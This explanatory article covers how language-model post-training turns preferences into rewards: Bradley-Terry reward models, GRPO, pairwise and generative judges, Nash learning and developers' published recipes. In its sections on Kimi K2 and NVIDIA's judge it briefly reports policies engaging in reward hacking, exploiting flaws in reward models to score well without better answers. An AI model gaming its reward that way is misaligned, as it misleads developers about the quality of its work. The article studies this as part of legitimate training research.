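# Why frontier post-training still uses scalar rewards rather than general-preference methods

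## Two ways to model preferences between answers

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. During post-training, developers turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and behaves well. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into three kinds of work. The first is fine-tuning on example answers, which teaches the model the format of instructions and replies. The second is tuning to human preferences, which largely concerns style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. The third is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and code.

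In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, each answer receives a reward, and an algorithm changes the model to make high-reward answers more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on people's judgments. In the standard recipe Lambert describes, developers train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's ratings.

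Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about people's judgments, and the dispute over scalar rewards starts with which assumption to make. One option is to assume that every answer has a score and that a person's choice between two answers reflects the gap between their scores. The other is to model the choice directly, without assuming that scores lie behind it.

### Comparisons and scores

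Developers could simply ask people to grade answers from 1 to 10. The trouble, as Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, explain, is that experts often give inconsistent grades to similar answers, and a model that fits absolute grades fits the inconsistency too. Two annotators who agree that one answer is the better of a pair may still grade it 6 and 9. A comparison keeps their agreement and drops the grades. (Grading can work well, Xiao and Zhu add, where data is abundant and consistent annotation is cheap.)

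For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, labelers ranked K answers to a prompt, and the developers split each ranking into K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers yielded six pairs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that, for rewards of a simple linear form, fitting the reward to such pairs recovers the true scores as data accumulates, though fitting it to whole rankings makes better use of the data.

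The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. Under the model, the probability that a person prefers y to another answer y′ is

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts how Ernst Zermelo published the formula in 1928 in work on chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The Elo ratings of chess players are closely related.

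In RLHF the score comes from a neural network, the scalar reward model. It is usually a language model with a new final layer: the network reads the prompt and one answer, and a linear map turns its internal state at the last position into a single number. Training needs only pairs, each with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, and the loss for one pair is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

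If the network scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the preferred answer 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all pairs, which amounts to finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. Xiao and Zhu point out that although the network learns from pairs, it scores each answer separately after training.

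### From scores to training

RLHF then looks for a policy (the field's word for the model considered as a rule for choosing answers) that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the policy's answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy π has moved from a reference model π_ref, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The objective includes this penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgment, so a policy that drifts far enough can produce bad answers that score well.

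*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) sets out the exact solution to this objective. The best policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A language model has too many possible answers to compute this directly, so developers sample answers and make many small updates instead.

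Two common algorithms for those updates are PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Both use the advantage, which is how much better an answer's reward is than some baseline. A positive advantage raises the answer's probability and a negative one lowers it, and both algorithms clip the update to limit how much a single step changes the policy. PPO takes its baseline from a value model, a network that predicts how much reward to expect from a partly written answer. This network is typically about as large as the policy, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which has no value model and instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

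Suppose the model writes four answers to one prompt and the reward model scores them 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.255. GRPO subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of about 1.57, 0, −0.39 and −1.18. The update makes the answer that scored 0.9 more likely and the answers that scored 0.4 and 0.2 less likely.

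The arithmetic is the same wherever the four numbers come from. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the same formula with a verifier that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If one of four answers is correct, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Among later variants, Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, according to *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves out the KL penalty.

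### Modelling the comparison itself

A general preference model takes a prompt x and two answers, y and y′, and returns a number P(y ≻ y′ | x) between 0 and 1, without scoring either answer separately. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) interpret this number as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. The only constraint is that swapping the answers must give the complementary probability, so P(y ≻ y′ | x) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y | x). The model can learn from the same human comparisons as a reward model. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Bradley-Terry is a special case, in which the log-odds of the preference, log(P/(1 − P)), equal the difference between two scores.

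Three answers are enough to see what the special case rules out. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.7, B to C with probability 0.7, and C to A with probability 0.7. Preferences that run in a circle like this are intransitive. They can arise, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes, when different attributes decide different comparisons: accuracy between A and B, say, clarity between B and C, and brevity between C and A. (How often real judgments behave this way is an empirical matter, and a contested one.)

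A general preference model can represent all three probabilities exactly, but Bradley-Terry cannot. Bradley-Terry treats log-odds as score differences, so the log-odds around the cycle must sum to (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0. But the log-odds of a 0.7 preference are log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.847, and three of them sum to about 2.54. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that scores that reproduce a set of preference probabilities exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.7, Bradley-Terry implies that A beats C with probability 0.84, but in the example that probability is 0.3.

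Developers can still fit the model to such data, and the fit will converge. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the best fit is where each item's expected number of wins equals its observed number. Each of the three answers wins 70% of the time against one rival and 30% against the other, so if every pair is compared equally often, all three have the same number of wins. They therefore get equal scores, and the fitted model predicts 0.5 for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.611 for a model with the true probabilities, and more data would not close that gap. Equal scores also give reinforcement learning no signal, since every advantage is zero and the KL-penalised optimum is just the reference model.

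Zhang and colleagues tested this with trained networks. They built four datasets with cyclic preferences (in one, instruction-following wins over honesty, honesty over helpfulness, and helpfulness over instruction-following) and fitted both kinds of model on top of the same small language model. The Bradley-Terry model picked the right winner for 50.0% to 62.9% of pairs across the datasets, and the general preference model for 100%. Any single ranking of three answers in a cycle gets at most two of the three pairs right, so a score-based model could not have scored much above 67%. The experiment confirms the algebra and shows that a network can learn the cycles. It doesn't show how common such cycles are, because the researchers built them into the data.

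### What to aim for when there is no score

Without scores to maximise, training needs another goal. Munos and colleagues propose a Nash policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time under the preference model. The name comes from game theory. Two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the probability of winning the comparison. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching policies.

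In the 0.7 cycle, a policy that always answers A loses 70% of the time to one that always answers C, and always answering B or C has the same weakness. Now take the policy that gives each answer a third of the time. Any fixed answer from an opponent wins against it with probability 0.7, 0.3 or 0.5, each a third of the time, which averages to exactly 0.5. No other mixture is safe:

- Always answering C beats any policy that gives A more often than B.
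- Always answering A beats any policy that gives B more often than C.
- Always answering B beats any policy that gives C more often than A.

A policy avoids losing to any of the three answers only if it gives each of them equally often. A real language model has an enormous number of possible answers, so finding a Nash policy for it takes specially designed algorithms.

Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy is also more stable. They imagine three almost equally common types of people whose combined preferences form a cycle. A tiny change in the mix changes which answer has the highest Bradley-Terry score, so the policy that maximises expected reward switches from always giving one answer to always giving another. The Nash policy still gives each of the three answers about a third of the time. The contrast is real, but the example somewhat favours the Nash policy, because it leaves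 out the KL penalty, which would smooth the jump, and assumes that a model should vary its answers when people disagree.

### Three meanings of "scalar reward"

People use "scalar reward" for three different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Sometimes the phrase refers to a network that reads one answer and outputs its score directly, which is the scalar reward model described above.

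"Scalar reward" sometimes means only that training uses one number per answer, whatever produced the number. A unit test or a language model acting as a judge can supply it. Xiao and Zhu note that the reward need not be differentiable, so any type of reward function will do. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a stage of reinforcement learning that used only rule-based rewards for accuracy, format and consistent language. A later stage added model-based preference rewards for helpfulness and safety. Nash learning also fits this description, because Munos and colleagues sample two answers, compute the probability that one beats the other, and use that probability as the reward.

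The strongest claim is that preferences themselves fit on one scale. Zeng and colleagues explain that a reward function can represent an order of preference when people can compare any two answers and their preferences are transitive. Bradley-Terry assumes more, because its rewards must also determine how often people prefer one answer to another. Xing gives an example in which people prefer A to B and A to C by about 60 to 40, and B to C by about 88 to 12. The majority preferences contain no cycle, and A beats both B and C. Yet the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A, because B's large margin over C outweighs A's two narrow ones.

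In practice, the three claims do not always hold together. For example, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, but its loss still assumes the Bradley-Terry model.

| Training method | A network scores each answer directly | One number per answer | Assumes preferences fit one scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
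| Reinforcement learning from unit tests | No | Yes | No, it measures correctness |
| DPO | No | No, it trains on pairs | Yes |
| Nash learning | No | Yes | No |

Developers of the most capable models still train on one number per answer, even though human preferences need not fit one scale and methods that drop this assumption have existed since 2023. Nash learning also gives its algorithm one number at a time, but that number comes from comparing an answer with other answers, whereas a scalar reward model scores each answer on its own. Explaining why developers still use scalar rewards therefore requires weighing the benefits and drawbacks of those comparisons.

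## What developers disclose about their reward signals

Several developers that publish their recipes no longer train their strongest models by RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward model, which has known faults as a model of preference. They still do reinforcement learning with one number per answer, but the number now comes from other sources. At Moonshot AI and NVIDIA, it has come from a judge that compares answers side by side.

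### The older recipe

OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022) with PPO against a scalar reward model. Meta also used a scalar reward model for Llama 3 (2024), but to choose fine-tuning data rather than for reinforcement learning. Meta sampled several answers to each prompt, fine-tuned on the one that scored highest, and then ran DPO on pairs of answers.

Scalar reward models were still in use in 2025. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on general tasks with three sources of reward: rules, a language model that checked answers against a reference, and, where no reference existed, a reward model that learned from human preferences and gave each answer a scalar score.

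Some developers don't use preferences at all. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), every prompt in that model's reinforcement-learning data has a programmatic check for correctness. The developers chose such prompts to avoid training a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". That works for a specialised model, but the dispute over reward signals is mostly about tasks whose quality no program can check, such as writing a good short story or giving tactful advice.

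### Judges that write before they score

A generative reward model is a language model that writes out a judgment of one or more answers before giving a score or verdict. Developers often give it a rubric, a written list of criteria. In a scalar reward model, the criteria are implicit in the weights.

DeepSeek has departed most explicitly from RLHF with a scalar reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two models with downloadable weights, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Its developers use rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, they note that the traditional approach is RLHF, which requires extensive human annotation to train a scalar reward model. They "dispense with these conventional scalar-based reward models" and use prompts with rubrics and a generative reward model that evaluates the policy's answers.

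DeepSeek uses the same network to write answers and to judge them, and trains both skills together with reinforcement learning. The developers argue that the model can then apply its general reasoning ability to judging, so a small and varied set of human annotations is enough.

A model that grades its own work may miss the same errors when judging that it missed when writing. Training the judge should help, but DeepSeek gives little detail on how it rewards good judging. It also reports superior performance without giving figures for a comparison with a scalar reward model, and it doesn't specify whether the judge reads one answer at a time or several. It calls the judge's output "scoring", which is weak evidence that the judge reads one at a time.

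DeepSeek no longer uses a scalar reward model, but it still trains on a scalar reward. Its optimiser, GRPO, can't use written criticism directly, so the judgment must first be converted into a number.

Moonshot AI had already built something similar for *Kimi K2* (2025), called the "self-critique rubric reward". Moonshot first fine-tunes the model on preference data to teach it to act as a critic. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to an open-ended prompt, and the critic ranks them by comparing pairs against rubrics. Some rubrics express the developers' core values for the assistant, and annotators write others for particular contexts. Others are meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy gets high rewards by exploiting flaws in the reward rather than writing better answers.

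Moonshot also partly addresses the blind-spot problem by continuing to update the critic on the model's answers to verifiable prompts, where a program can check which answers are right. Moonshot expects the improvement to carry over to subjective tasks. That seems plausible for finding a faulty step in a long argument, but less plausible for judging a poem.

Kimi K2 is therefore a trillion-parameter model whose training for subjective tasks rests on pairwise comparisons. The comparisons feed a fairly conventional algorithm, however. For each prompt, training minimises the average over the sampled answers of

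(r(x, y) − r̄(x) − τ · log(π(y | x) / π_old(y | x)))²,

where r̄(x) is the group's average reward, π_old is the policy that wrote the answers, and τ controls how far the policy moves. The expression is zero when the logarithm equals (r − r̄)/τ. With τ set to 1 for illustration, an answer whose reward is 0.5 above average should become about 1.65 times as likely, and one that is 0.5 below average should become about 0.61 times as likely. Each answer enters the formula through a single reward r(x, y). Moonshot's account of the algorithm gives no formula for turning the critic's ranking into that reward.

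The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training method that still subtracts the group average and makes greater use of generative reward models. Moonshot uses rule-based rewards for tasks with verifiable solutions. For chat, coding, search and producing documents and other artifacts, it uses generative reward models to assess qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and appearance, sometimes in addition to a verified reward. It uses several alternative rubrics to keep the policy from overfitting to one.

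Answer length also affects the same scalar reward. In alternating phases of training, an answer receives no reward if it exceeds a token budget on a problem the model already solves often enough. In a test on an earlier model, this shortened output by 25% to 30% with little effect on performance.

### NVIDIA's pairwise judge

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* gives a fuller account of how NVIDIA's judge compares answers. The judge reads a conversation and two candidate answers, then predicts a score for each answer and a ranking score for the pair. Developers can also give it principles to judge by. In that case, it predicts all three scores for each principle before predicting the overall scores, and only the overall scores serve as reward.

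NVIDIA says it invested in this judge because of reward hacking. As its policies became larger and more capable, they exploited weaknesses in the reward model more often, particularly when the reward model was smaller or weaker. Judges that reason before deciding reduced the problem but left substantial failures, so the company built a new judge from the 550-billion-parameter Ultra model itself.

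After each round of training, the developers look for weaknesses on internal chat benchmarks and target them in the next round. The principles also let them change the judge's criteria without retraining it, whereas changing a Bradley-Terry reward model's criteria would normally require new comparisons and another fit. This advantage would probably matter to a developer even if human preferences never formed cycles.

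NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* training guide, which reproduces part of the pipeline, includes a model specialized for chat, whose reward comes only from a judge that compares answers in pairs. Each training step uses 128 prompts, with 16 answers per prompt. For an earlier model, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA built the judge from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, compared every pair of answers to a prompt and aggregated the scores. It also adjusted the reward for length and gave a bonus to concise answers of sufficient quality.

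Here an answer's score can depend on the answer it is compared with. If developers average those scores over many comparisons with different answers, the result resembles a win-rate reward, which is an answer's average probability of beating other answers from the current model. This is as close as the published recipes from 2026 come to training on general preferences, but neither NVIDIA nor Moonshot describes a Nash policy as its goal.

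### From a written verdict to one number

Developers have several ways to convert a judgment into a reward, and each loses something. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, includes three of them:

- The judge answers yes or no to whether the answer is good, and the score is the log-probability of "yes".
- The judge gives an integer from 1 to 10, and a program extracts it from the text. After three failed attempts, the answer gets a 5.
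- The judge ranks four answers, which receive 4, 3, 2 and 1 points.

An integer score is easy to understand but coarse. If a judge gives every answer in a group an 8, GRPO computes an advantage of zero for each, and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, describe a common method for computing rewards with a judge that compares pairs of answers. The policy writes one reference answer by choosing the most probable token at each step. The judge then compares each sampled answer with the reference, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the token that names the sampled answer as the winner. This works badly when the judge reasons before giving its verdict, because the reasoning has usually determined the verdict by then. The probability therefore tends to be close to 0 or 1 and no longer shows how close the two answers were in quality.

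Wang and colleagues instead compare the sampled answers with one another and reward each answer for its number of wins. If a judge ranks four answers consistently, they win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, which GRPO turns into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Any consistent ranking of four answers gives the same advantages, whether the best answer is far ahead or barely ahead. Win counts therefore can't reflect the size of quality gaps in this case, although Wang and colleagues argue that they do in general. The reward-model scores in the earlier GRPO example did show that one answer was much better than the rest.

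A different problem arises when three answers form a cycle, because each has one win and every advantage is zero, as with Bradley-Terry. Wang and colleagues deal with this by asking the judge about each pair several times and applying a version of the Kemeny rule, which looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts. If A beats B by 5 verdicts to 0, B beats C by 4 to 1, and C beats A by 3 to 2, the procedure accepts A over B and then B over C. Together these imply A over C, so the procedure overrules the 3–2 verdict, and A, B and C end up with 2, 1 and 0 wins.

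Overruling the judge's narrowest verdict makes sense if the cycle came from noise. But if people really do prefer C to A, doing so trains the model against their preference. Either way, the procedure forces every group of answers onto a single scale, even if the developer uses a pairwise judge throughout training.

### Merging specialists by distillation

DeepSeek also changed how it produces the final model. Its previous pipeline included a stage of reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. For V4, the developers train more than ten specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction-following, and then merge them by on-policy distillation. The final model, called the student, writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' predictions at each step of those answers. Its loss is

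L = Σ_i w_i · KL(π ‖ π_i),

where π is the student, π_i is a specialist and w_i is that specialist's weight. "On-policy" means that the student learns from text it wrote itself rather than from text the specialists wrote.

No judge scores a whole answer at this stage. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses the same general approach and gives each token its own advantage, which is roughly the log of the specialist's probability for the token minus the log of the student's. For example, the advantage is 1.10 if the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, and −1.61 if the specialist gives it 0.1 and the student 0.5.

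It would be a mistake to conclude that scalar rewards have dropped out, because they shaped the specialists. Suppose that a specialist π_E has reached the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, and let Z be the factor, which depends only on the prompt, that makes its probabilities sum to one. Then

KL(π ‖ π_E) = log Z − (1/β) · (E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)).

The expression in the large brackets is the ordinary RLHF objective, so a student that moves closer to the specialist also raises the reward the specialist trained on. This equivalence is only approximate, because real specialists stop short of the optimum and their training objectives differ in detail. A chat specialist still passes on to the student what it learned from its judge.

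NVIDIA adopted distillation because its mixed reinforcement learning covered so many environments that each one supplied only a small part of any batch. The results were good but uneven. On Terminal Bench 2.0, which tests work in a computer terminal, the student's score rose from 44.5 to 54.0, above the specialist's 50.0. On Multi-Challenge, which tests conversations with several turns, it rose from 60.3 to 63.8, slightly above the specialist's 63.3. On Humanity's Last Exam, which asks very hard academic questions, it rose only from 25.6 to 26.7, while the specialist scored 32.1. NVIDIA's explanation is that the specialist had learned lines of reasoning that the student rarely produced, and a specialist can give little useful guidance on reasoning the student never attempts.

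DeepSeek compares the probabilities that the student and the specialist assign to every token in the vocabulary at each position, because using only the token the student chose makes the updates noisy and often destabilises training. NVIDIA tried this and found no improvement, and results on some agentic benchmarks were worse, but it cautions against drawing a general conclusion about the method.

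Moonshot seems to have moved in the same direction. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. According to notes on *Kimi K3* by Diogenes / Oratis, the pipeline uses reinforcement learning to train nine experts, each for one combination of domain and effort, and then distils from all of them. Neither the abstract nor the launch post from Kimi (2026) identifies the source of the rewards, though generative judges are the natural guess given K2 and K2.5.

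### A possible exception, and the closed models

Cohere's Command A (2025) is the closest to an exception. One stage of its preference training used SRPO (self-improving robust preference optimization), which doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. SRPO sets up a game between a policy that writes an answer and an improver that tries to write a better one. Training favors answers that the improver can't easily improve. This resembles Nash learning, but the players have unequal roles because the improver sees the policy's answer first. Command A is evidence that a commercial developer found a use for this kind of objective. It doesn't show how well the objective would work alone, because Cohere alternated SRPO with online training against a reward model.

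The table below gives the recipes for tasks without an automatic check, except for Mellum 2, which has no such tasks. "None stated" means the developers describe no Nash objective.

| Model | Source of the reward | Answers the judge reads at once | What reaches the optimiser | Nash objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Scalar reward model | One | Its score | No |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Scalar reward model | One | Selected answers, then pairs for DPO | No |
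| Command A (2025) | Preference pairs and a reward model | Varies by stage | Pairs in SRPO, scores in online training | Related game in one stage |
| Qwen3 (2025) | Scalar reward model, alongside other rewards | One | Its score | None stated |
| *Kimi K2* | The policy as critic, with rubrics | Two | One reward per answer | None stated |
| *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | Generative judges with several rubrics | Not stated | One reward per answer | None stated |
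| *DeepSeek-V4* | The policy as judge, with rubrics | Not stated | One reward per answer, then distillation | None stated |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | Generative judge | Two | Aggregated scores, adjusted for length | None stated |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Generative judge, with optional principles | Two | Overall scores, then distillation | None stated |
| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | Programmatic checks | No judge | Result of the check | None stated |

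These models trail the strongest ones. DeepSeek puts V4 about three to six months behind the frontier on reasoning, and Kimi's launch post for K3 places it behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The leading companies have published much less about their rewards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025) listed human feedback, Constitutional AI (training guided by written principles) and the training of character traits. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (2025) said that its reasoning models are trained through reinforcement learning to think before answering. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) was a little more specific, mentioning both verifiable rewards and "model-based generative rewards".

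Descriptions at this level of detail fit almost any design. "Human feedback" could mean a Bradley-Terry model, a general preference model or a few hundred examples for calibrating a judge. A company would have commercial reasons to keep quiet about either a valuable Nash method or a very good scalar reward model. Google DeepMind researchers worked on Nash learning, but that doesn't tell us whether Gemini uses it. The claim that frontier post-training relies on scalar rewards is based on the open recipes and extended to the closed ones by analogy.

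In the open recipes, developers choose between a reward model that learns scores from comparisons and a generative judge that reasons in text. Those who have switched to generative judges cite annotation costs, reward hacking and the ability to change criteria, but not intransitive preferences. A judge that gives each answer a score out of 10 still puts all answers on one scale, so the theoretical objection to a single scale applies to it as much as to the reward model it replaced.

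### Whether generative judges give better rewards

Generative judges seem to perform better on unfamiliar material. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan et al., 2024) reports that trained generative judges matched Bradley-Terry models on data similar to their training data and beat them by 10% to 45% on other tasks. Language models prompted to judge without this training did worse than Bradley-Terry models on the familiar data.

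RewardBench 2 (2025), in which a judge must usually pick the best of four answers, is less favorable to language models as judges. When the benchmark came out, the best Bradley-Terry models and the best prompted language models all scored about 76% or 77%. A developer therefore couldn't count on beating a good reward model just by prompting a powerful general-purpose model to judge answers. This doesn't contradict Mahan and colleagues, since the prompted models had no special training as judges.

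Developers need a reward that improves the policy, and picking the better answer is also only a proxy for that. Wang and colleagues tested both abilities in a Bradley-Terry model and a generative judge, which they trained from the same 3-billion-parameter language model on the same preference data. The generative judge was clearly better at choosing between answers on the benchmarks RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but most of that lead disappeared when its verdict probabilities served as the reward in reinforcement learning.

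They blame the conversion to a number, and their other results support this. Replacing rewards based on verdict probabilities with rewards based on rankings raised scores from 35.8% to 41.3% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, from 8.0% to 11.2% on the harder Arena-Hard v2, and from 52.9% to 57.3% on MMLU-Redux, a test of knowledge. These sizeable gains came from a better way of using comparisons, and GRPO still received a single scalar reward for each answer.

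*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used 4-billion-parameter judges to train policies of the same size, and rated the policies on an Elo scale. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others answered immediately. The table shows the highest rating a policy reached with each kind of judge, where reported, and the rating at step 460 for policies trained with judges that reasoned.

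| Judge | Peak rating | Rating at step 460 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately, trained to judge | 961 | – |
| Answers immediately, untrained | 476 | – |
| Reasons first, trained to judge | 803 | 501 |
| Reasons first, untrained | – | 542 |

Training the judge raised the policy's peak score, both for the judge that reasoned first and for the one that answered immediately. But the policy that learned from the trained reasoning judge lost about 300 points after its peak and ended up below the policy that learned from the untrained reasoning judge. Of the two trained judges, the one that answered immediately produced the higher peak, even though reasoning is supposed to be the main strength of generative judges. In a separate experiment with successive versions of a reasoning judge, the version that was most accurate on a fixed test did not train the best policy.

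These models are small, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, the results weaken any argument that infers usefulness for training from accuracy alone. This includes arguments for generative judges and for general preference models, whose advocates often begin by showing that these models predict people's choices better than Bradley-Terry does.

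## The practical case for scalar rewards

Researchers who build scalar reward models and pointwise judges (judges that see one answer at a time) defend them mostly on practical grounds. Liu and Wang (2026) state the central point in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*: "A pairwise judge assigns no value to a single response." Developers can store a single answer's score, sort by it, average it and add it to other scores. To do the same with pairwise verdicts, they must first convert them into scores.

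Reuse also matters because human judgment is expensive. Reinforcement learning samples too many answers for people to rate during training, so RLHF trains a model to imitate their ratings, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. A developer who has paid for that model would like to use it for more than one job.

### One scorer, several jobs

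The simplest use of a scorer is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the user sees the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models this way, having each choose among 16 answers per prompt on seven benchmarks of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with their best-of-n results, so accuracy is a fairly good guide for choosing a best-of-n scorer.

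Rejection sampling, which Meta used for Llama 3, fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring answers. The scores can also be used to choose pairs for DPO. Liu and Wang sampled eight answers per prompt, scored them and paired the best with the worst. Eight scores are enough to determine which answer ranks higher in each of the 28 possible pairs.

A developer can also use a scorer to filter existing data, keeping only the example answers whose scores meet a cutoff or fall in the top fraction. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen et al., 2025) describes several methods that fine-tune on answers a reward model has selected.

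Developers compare checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) by running each one on the same prompts and averaging its scores. *GOPO* (2026) tracks the average reward on training prompts and on a held-out set. It then uses a pairwise judge to compare the finished policies, so that the evaluation doesn't rely on the reward model alone.

Liu and Wang's own judge, ReVeR, is an example of pointwise scoring. It writes a rubric from the instruction, then checks each answer separately, running code for mechanical rules such as word limits. An answer gets one point for each hard rule it satisfies, plus a fraction below one for graded qualities such as clarity. An answer that satisfies three rules with an average quality of 80 out of 100 scores 3 + 80/101, or 3.79, while one that satisfies two rules with perfect quality scores 2.99, so quality can never make up for a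 broken rule.

On IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions, using the ReVeR judge to choose the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 75.3% to 85.1%, 3.7 points above the strongest rival. This result supports ReVeR, but it is weaker evidence for pointwise judging, because pairwise judges could also run code and the ones in the study could only read the text.

Existing reward models don't always work well for training a new policy. Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models, and some of the most accurate ones barely helped, mainly because results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different models. They advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model rather than download the model itself. A ready-made reward model is safer for choosing among answers than for reinforcement learning.

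### Comparing scores across prompts

Cutoffs cause a subtler problem. The Bradley-Terry loss only compares answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant c(x) to the scores for each prompt x doesn't change the loss. Suppose two answers to one prompt score 3 and 1, and two answers to another score −1 and −3. In each pair, the model predicts that the higher-scoring answer is preferred with probability 0.88. A filter that keeps scores above 0 would keep both answers to the first prompt and discard both answers to the second, even though nothing in the training data supports that choice.

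Ordinary preference data doesn't determine the constants. They aren't random, though, because one network produces all the scores, and they may partly reflect real differences in quality.

Most of the jobs above are unaffected by a constant added to every score for a prompt. Best-of-n and rejection sampling compare answers to one prompt, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant leaves their ranking intact. Checkpoint comparisons are also unaffected if both checkpoints answer the same prompts, because each prompt's constant enters both averages and cancels. The constants may not cancel if one average comes from last month's user requests and the other from this month's.

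Uses that depend on the absolute score need more work. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), routing requests between models or blocking unsafe answers requires a further calibration layer that converts scores into probabilities. Developers commonly centre scores by subtracting a single average from all of them, but this removes only a constant shared by every prompt. To remove constants that differ between prompts, a developer could subtract the starting model's average score on each prompt, though this also erases any real difference in how well that model handles the prompts.

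Another option is to collect comparisons between answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory allows this and that it can make annotation more reliable, because such answers tend to differ more in quality and annotators would face fewer close calls. However, annotators would also have to make some odd comparisons, such as between a good poem and a correct proof.

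### Adding learned scores to other rewards

PPO and GRPO need only one number per answer, so a developer can train on both test results and reward model scores in the same run. For example, a batch might contain one mathematics prompt and one chat prompt, each with four answers. A checker gives each mathematics answer 0 or 1, and a reward model scores the chat answers.

| Answer | Mathematics reward | Advantage | Chat reward | Advantage |
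|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 7.2 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 6.8 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.00 | 6.4 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.00 | 5.6 | −1.52 |

The mathematics group's rewards have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while the chat group's have an average of 6.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.59. GRPO subtracts each group's own average and divides by its standard deviation, so the advantages are on similar scales. If it subtracted the whole batch's average of 3.5 instead, every chat answer would get a positive advantage and even the correct mathematics answers would get a negative one. Subtracting the group average also removes the constant that the reward model adds to every answer's reward for that prompt.

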